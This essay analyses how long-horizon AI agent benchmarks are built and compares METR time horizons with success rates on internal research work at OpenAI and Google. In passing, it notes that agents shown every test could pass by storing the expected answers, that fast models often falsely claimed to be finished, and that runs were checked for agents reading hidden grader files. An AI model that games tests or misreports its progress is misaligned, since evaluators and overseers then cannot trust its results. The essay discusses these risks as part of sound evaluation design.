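Suppose an evaluator wants to turn the two-week rebuild of a program into a test. The task has to meet five conditions:

- The work has to form one connected project. Forty commands that share no code would only make a two-hour task done forty times.
- The goal has to be clear, because the agent usually has nobody to ask. The instructions should settle, for example, whether the new program must reproduce the old one's bugs.
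- Checking the result has to be affordable. Eight hours of expert review per run is too expensive for hundreds of runs.
- The model should not have seen the answer in training, since the test would then partly measure memory.
- Someone has to be able to estimate the human time, or the result has no place on the scale of task length.

Meeting one condition often makes another harder to meet. If the task is to recreate an existing program, the evaluator can run the original and record what it does to get the correct answers. But if its source code is public, models have probably trained on it. A newly invented program avoids this problem, but somebody has to write the specification, a working solution and the tests. At Kwa and colleagues' rate for expert work, the solution alone would cost about $11,500.

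Showing an agent the tests makes the goal clearer but can also make cheating easier. An agent that sees every test can pass by storing the expected answers, while one that sees none may write a good program that fails because of a rule it could not have guessed. Dividing a long task into parts that a grader can check separately makes scoring easier, but if the parts are fully independent, the task becomes a collection of short ones.

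It is easiest to estimate how long people take on familiar kinds of work, but that work is also the most likely to resemble an agent's training data. Nobody has timed people on WeirdML's unusual problems, for example. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people finish faster when they use AI, which shortens an agent's measured time horizon even if its ability hasn't changed. An estimate for a two-week project therefore has to state whether the person has AI tools.

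The best design also depends on the purpose of the test. Peng and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that measure how a system would perform in use from benchmarks that help explain its failures. A realistic project is better for measuring performance, while explaining failures requires states that evaluators can save and replay. In real work, a client may change the goal after seeing a first version. Fixing the goal in advance lets evaluators give every agent the same task, but then they can't test how agents respond to such changes.

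### Rebuilding existing software

Reimplementation tasks meet most of these conditions with little effort. The evaluator chooses a working program and asks the agent to write a new one that behaves the same way. The evaluator can then run both programs on hundreds of inputs and compare their outputs without expert judgement.

In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of this kind. Agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase.

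The number of lines is only a rough guide to how long a person would take. A programmer writing 200 finished lines an hour would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, to write 16,000 lines. At 50 lines an hour, the job would take eight weeks. Both figures fit METR's description of the tasks as weeks long, but they are two doublings apart on the time-horizon scale, or almost nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. The estimate also depends on whether the programmer can read the original code and mainly has to translate it, or can only run the program and has to discover its behaviour by experiment. A fair human baseline would give people the same access as the agent.

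Success on a task this long can be consistent with METR's measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, an agent would complete 24% of 80-hour tasks and 12% of 320-hour tasks. Evaluators who try several projects that each take weeks should therefore expect some successes. To show that agents do better than the curve predicts, evaluators would have to choose a set of projects in advance and report the success rate on all of them.

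The METR employee's post argues that agents do better on certain projects than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest. It mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) or ported a giant game. The results were imperfect, but each project would take a person many weeks or months. These examples show what agents can sometimes do, but not how often they fail at similar projects, because people are more likely to publicise a working compiler than a broken one.

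An agent may also remember the original code. Asking for a different programming language makes direct copying harder, but a model that knows how the original program is organised still has less to work out. Evaluators can reduce this advantage by choosing obscure programs. They can also change the original's behaviour before the test, for instance by altering a file format or a rounding rule, so that code written from memory fails. If agents did much worse on altered programs than on equally difficult unaltered ones, a likely explanation would be that they had relied on memory for the unaltered ones.

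### Reconstruction from examples

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the task construction. It keeps the 46 terminal tasks from the first version, repairs faults in them and adds 31 more, for a total of 77. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program without seeing its code.

To build such a task, the designers start with a working program, such as one that simulates how sound travels through a room. They choose settings that affect its results, run it with different combinations of those settings and record the outputs. The agent receives six of these combinations with their outputs, together with the tools it needs. It must write a program that also gives the right results for three combinations it has not seen. Other tasks use laser scans of landscapes or diagrams of molecules.

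The designers accept a task only if the reference solution runs reproducibly and gets full marks on the hidden cases. The starting files must also leave the agent with real work to do. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 15 models tested, checks whether the instructions give enough information to pass without revealing the hidden answers.

The hidden cases catch an agent that has only stored the six published outputs, but they would miss a model that remembers the original program from training, because the code it writes would also be correct for the hidden settings.

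Each run can last up to three hours, twice the limit in the first version, and a grader checks the work every 30 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its lead came from the reconstruction tasks. In the table, a task is solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the credit.

| Tasks | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Average score, GPT-6 Astra | Average score, GPT-5.6 Sol |
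|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reconstruction tasks | 24 | 18 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 47 other tasks | 13 | 14 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| All 77 tasks | 37 | 32 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Reconstruction tasks make up 39% of the suite. If they made up less than a quarter, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher average score. Which model scores higher therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the designers built, and a method that makes one kind easier to build will tend to increase that kind's share.

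The regular checks show how much the time limit matters. Of the tasks that agents solved, they solved 42% after the first hour and 21% after the second hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. It needed fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol (a median of 58 against 68), but each step took an average of 141 seconds, so it had time for fewer than 80 steps in three hours.

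At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra solved reconstruction tasks in a median of 26 minutes. Neither that time nor the three-hour limit shows whether a person would need a day or a week, so neither is enough to place the tasks on METR's scale.

The scaffold also helps agents by checking their work when they claim to have finished and restarting them if they haven't. The fastest models often claimed to be done long before they were. Those early claims would have ended the run in a test that accepted the first submission, so the scores may overstate how well agents would do on work that nobody can check for them.

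Repeated grading also creates security problems. If a check halfway through a run leaves files behind, the agent could find hidden answers in them when it resumes work. Li and colleagues separated the grader from the agent's running programs, cleared the grader's records after each check, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had read hidden files. They also fixed three faults that had prevented some tasks from producing any score, and reran the affected attempts.

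### Simulated networks and businesses

Evaluators can also build a simulated world that responds to the agent's actions and record how far the agent gets. AISI's 20-hour attack scenario, for example, has 32 steps in a simulated computer network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even 40 attempts with the same share of successes would leave an interval of 17% to 47%. If we assume that all 32 steps are equally hard and that the agent cannot recover from a mistake, a 30% success rate implies that it gets each step right about 96% of the time, with a narrower interval of about 92% to 99%. However, all ten attempts used the same network, so they are weak evidence about other tasks that take 20 hours.

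A simulation can also be long without being difficult at any point, as in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. It counts as one connected task under METR's test, because what the agent can sell today depends on what it ordered earlier. But the designer can lengthen it just by simulating more days. If a person needed five minutes for each simulated day, a year of business would take about 30 hours and two years would take about 60.

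The second year would test whether the agent can keep track of orders, stock and money over a longer record, but it would require little new knowledge or planning. The second half of a 60-hour software project, by contrast, may depend on a difficult design decision made in the first half. A 30-hour result on a vending simulation would therefore be a poor guide to 30-hour programming tasks, even if evaluators had timed people on both.

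### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

In a post from early 2026, a METR employee expected agents to have a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite, but warned that METR might struggle to create new tasks that could measure this.

On 20 November, METR published its next attempt, a report by Kinniment and colleagues on how well public models perform at work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The outlet gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, close to the 131 days in the January update.

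Longer tasks raise the limit of what a suite can measure, but their human completion times are the least certain. In his analysis of the earlier suite for METR, Barry found that errors in these times tend to make the 50% horizon too long for agents near that limit. They also make 80% horizons too short, by about 20% according to his very uncertain estimate. Harder tasks should reduce the bias in the 50% horizon because strong agents would no longer be near the limit, but larger errors in the new tasks' human times could cancel out some of this benefit.

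The open-ended tasks test judgement. They include the two tasks that models did badly on: designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar and still not be one METR would use. A comparison with people would help to interpret both results, because the models' lack of useful designs would be less striking if METR's researchers also rejected most of their colleagues' proposals.

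Matt Putz, a co-author of this report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Small samples are part of the difficulty. If experts reviewed 20 designs and found none useful, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A model whose rate had risen from 1% to 10% would have a 12% chance of producing no useful design among its next 20, so the evaluators could miss a tenfold improvement. Reviewing hundreds of designs would solve this problem but would take much of the researchers' time.

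### Which long tasks get built

Long tasks are easiest to build when they have a ready specification and an automatic test, and agents may be unusually good at these tasks. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work because a program has to be able to judge success or failure.

Training can make this bias worse. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. A task that is easy to check is therefore convenient for both the evaluator and the developer, who can train the model on many similar tasks.

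Suppose 20% of two-week software projects have a clear specification and an automatic test, and an agent completes 60% of these projects and 10% of the others. A benchmark made only of the checkable projects would give the agent a success rate of 60%, although its success rate on all two-week projects is 20%. Adding more checkable projects would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

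The results of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 fit this concern. Twenty of the 47 ordinary tasks were not solved by any model, compared with only 4 of the 30 reconstruction tasks, which come with examples that agents can use to test their own programs. Of the nine tasks on which no model earned more than a fifth of the credit, eight required the agent to find and repair faults in an analysis.

However, programs grade all 77 tasks, so automatic grading alone cannot explain the difference. The agents may do better on some tasks because they have examples to test against.

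METR's judgement tasks are further evidence, since models did badly on work that needs expert reviewers. But METR has only a few of these tasks, and designing an evaluation differs from a coding project in other ways besides being harder to check. The bias also affects the level of a benchmark score more clearly than its trend. Agents are improving at less tidy work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates their success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours at 23% in March and 46% in October.

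Evaluators could reduce the bias by choosing projects before deciding how to grade them. They might draw 100 two-week projects at random from companies' records, build automatic tests where possible and pay experts to review some of the rest. If they could build tests for only 20 projects and the agent completed 12 of them, its success rate on all 100 would be between 12% and 92%, depending on the other 80. Expert reviews of just ten of those 80, chosen at random, would narrow the range considerably. If the agent completed one of the ten, its estimated success rate on all 100 would be 20%. Such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error, but the true rate would probably be below 50%.

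## Benchmark hours and hours of real work

Billions of people still spend part of their day writing emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this puzzle when the best agents had 50% horizons of about an hour. It also applies to an agent with a horizon of twelve hours, which one might expect to do a large part of an office worker's day. One explanation is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that help agents. We can now estimate how much those differences matter, because OpenAI and Google released data in 2026 on how often agents succeed at real tasks inside the two companies.

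### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues name four differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores the tasks, so each needs a goal that a program can check. The agent works alone, with no colleagues or rival agents to respond to. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource. Mistakes do little harm because the agent can usually undo them and try again, whereas a wrong command in a company's live database might permanently destroy customer records.

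Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's suite has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. Thomas Kwa points out in his note for METR that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do so without any.

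Kwa and colleagues also scored most of their tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 complicating factors each one had. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the possibility of irreversible mistakes and the use of limited resources as examples. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents' success rates on messy tasks were lower than the tasks' length would predict, by about 8 percentage points per extra factor. But their success rates improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones.

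This suggests that horizons are shorter in ordinary work than on the suite but may grow at a similar rate. We can't infer from this how much shorter they are. If the same relation held for a research paper with 12 factors, success would be about 70 points lower than on an average task in the suite, but nobody has tested the relation that far.

### What the companies measured

In September, OpenAI reported how well coding agents did on tasks its researchers gave them. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A task's length is an estimate of how long a person would take to do it. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

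Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 60% of tasks of this length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention.

The headline figures in OpenAI's November update are for tasks that agents completed without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A reader who compared these rates with those in the September post could mistake the removal of human help for a decline in ability.

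The results also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for research at OpenAI averages over all these jobs, so it would change if researchers asked for more monitoring and less programming.

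Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a very similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

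### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Naam used the companies' data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the raw data would give, because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

He then compared these horizons with ones estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five-point increase in ECI. Extending that relation to newer models gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its internal one, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its internal one.

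Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. On the METR chart that Naam shows, the longest 80% horizon is Claude Mythos Preview's, at about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The remaining factor of about two depends on whether the relation with the index holds for newer models. The comparison also assumes that the researchers were using models similar to the one with that index score. If many of them used older or cheaper models for routine requests, the gap would look larger than it is.

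A bigger problem is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI's tasks come from its own projects, so its estimates may be for people who already know the code and would need much less time. In METR's repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7.

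Naam replies that experts are at most about ten times faster than newcomers, so this explanation still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. METR's ratios come from only four issues, too few to show whether ten is the right limit. If the estimates already describe a newcomer's time, this correction doesn't apply.

Impossible requests also shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% of them to reach 50%. With a slope of about 0.66, which fits OpenAI's October figures, this makes the 80% horizon 2.8 times shorter and the 50% horizon 1.4 times shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, and he says that his overall conclusions don't depend much on its size. Adjusting for requests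 that are merely ambiguous is harder to justify, because working out what a colleague wants is part of most jobs.

The choice of tasks can bias the results in either direction. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine requests and 20% of difficult ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 40%. A new agent succeeds at 70% and 30%, but researchers trust it more, so three quarters of their requests are now difficult. The overall rate is still 40%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of work. If researchers instead learned to avoid requests that usually fail, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agent.

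Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this problem, warning that part of the increase between March and October may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In a September post, OpenAI had found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hide progress if those tasks were also harder than other tasks of the same length.

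The classifier may also accept work that an expert reviewer would send back, in which case even the internal horizons are too long. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could favour agents, because work that is easy to check more often has a clear outcome.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would push back the predicted dates without overturning the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. Naam accepts this point and notes that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

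The growth rate also matters most to how others have used Naam's work. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who argued that exponential benchmark trends point to the rapid arrival of very powerful AI.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose that METR's logistic curve applies and that each band of tasks can be represented by its geometric middle, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer. The two rates for each month then determine a 50% and an 80% horizon:

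| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than on METR's suite. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents' odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% is therefore compatible with rapid growth at 50%.

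The implied 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is probably a coincidence, because his figure includes adjustments that this calculation leaves out. Changes in what researchers delegated could have affected both growth rates.

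### How unreliable agents can still be useful

A short 80% horizon does not mean that agents are useful only for short tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability p at a job that would take a person t minutes, and the person spends c minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the expected saving is

p × t − c.

At OpenAI's October success rates, giving an agent a three-hour task saves 83 minutes on average, before subtracting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. A six-hour task saves 126 minutes, although the agent usually fails. A ten-minute task with an 80% success rate saves only eight minutes. A researcher who needs half an hour to explain and check each task should therefore delegate the two long tasks and do the short one.

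This assumes that the researcher notices every failure and that failed attempts do no damage. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because errors are damaging or hard to find. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision, since work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless seem to find the agents very valuable. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. By October, the average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Surveys and usage show that people want the agents, but they do not measure how much faster research is going.

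METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Naam's numbers. METR judged that AI-assisted research was probably responsible for most of the roughly twofold acceleration there. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Naam replies that agents need not be the cause of faster progress. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic also required METR to redact some of its most important evidence, so METR's conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. Google's finding of no significant overall acceleration also supports Naam's view, though it concerns a different company with different models.

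Both sides could be partly right. Agents that fail at most six-hour tasks could still speed up research considerably if checking their work takes little effort and people use them on the right parts of the research. Agents could also improve rapidly on benchmarks while slower tasks, such as deciding which experiments to run, limit the overall pace of research.

### Horizons outside software

METR has found equally large gaps between benchmarks. It applied its method to other domains and found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, so an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks. Kwa attributes the difference partly to poor perception. He also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real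 world at about two minutes.

Horizons grew at similar rates in most of these domains, although more slowly for self-driving cars. This supports the idea that a trend can carry over to another domain even if the number of hours does not. Naam's gap is less surprising given that the same method produces horizons that differ by a factor of 40 or more between two sets of benchmark tasks. Horizons for research inside a company could easily differ from those on METR's suite by a similar amount.

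On some benchmarks, long tasks are hardly more difficult for agents than short ones. SWE-Lancer may be one of these, since a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. The length of a video is also a poor measure of the work needed to answer a question about it, because watching the video may take an hour, but someone who can search the transcript might find the answer in three minutes.

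A horizon means little on benchmarks where task length barely affects success. Suppose an agent improves from 55% to 60% success on one-hour tasks. If the fitted curve has a slope of 1, the agent's 50% horizon rises from 1.2 hours to 1.5 hours, but if the slope is only 0.1, the same improvement raises it from 7 hours to 58 hours. This happens because a flatter curve reaches 50% only at much longer task lengths.

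### Which uses of a horizon hold up

Benchmark horizons are most reliable for ranking agents on work similar to the tasks in the suite. Every agent attempts the same tasks, so if the human times are all too long by the same factor, the order of the agents does not change. The ranking may be wrong for other kinds of work, because an agent that writes excellent code may be poor at reading a screen, and two agents with similar horizons may differ in how well they ask for clarification.

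Tracking a trend also works fairly well, at least at 50% success. The messier half of METR's tasks, most of the other domains and the rough calculation from OpenAI's data all suggest a similar kind of growth. A trend at 80% has less support, and OpenAI's data suggest much slower growth there. Estimating when agents will be able to do a month of ordinary work requires knowing the level as well as the growth rate. At METR's doubling time, a tenfold error in the level would move the date by about 14 months.

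A benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what a company can delegate. It leaves out how much the company's tasks depend on inside knowledge, how long checking takes and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do. A company could measure these by giving an agent a random sample of its own tasks and recording the time people spend on instructions, checking and repairs. Kwa recommends similar data, such as screen recordings, for estimating how much agents speed up research. If a team finds that it spends 20 minutes checking a three-hour task, it can decide whether a 46% success rate is high enough.
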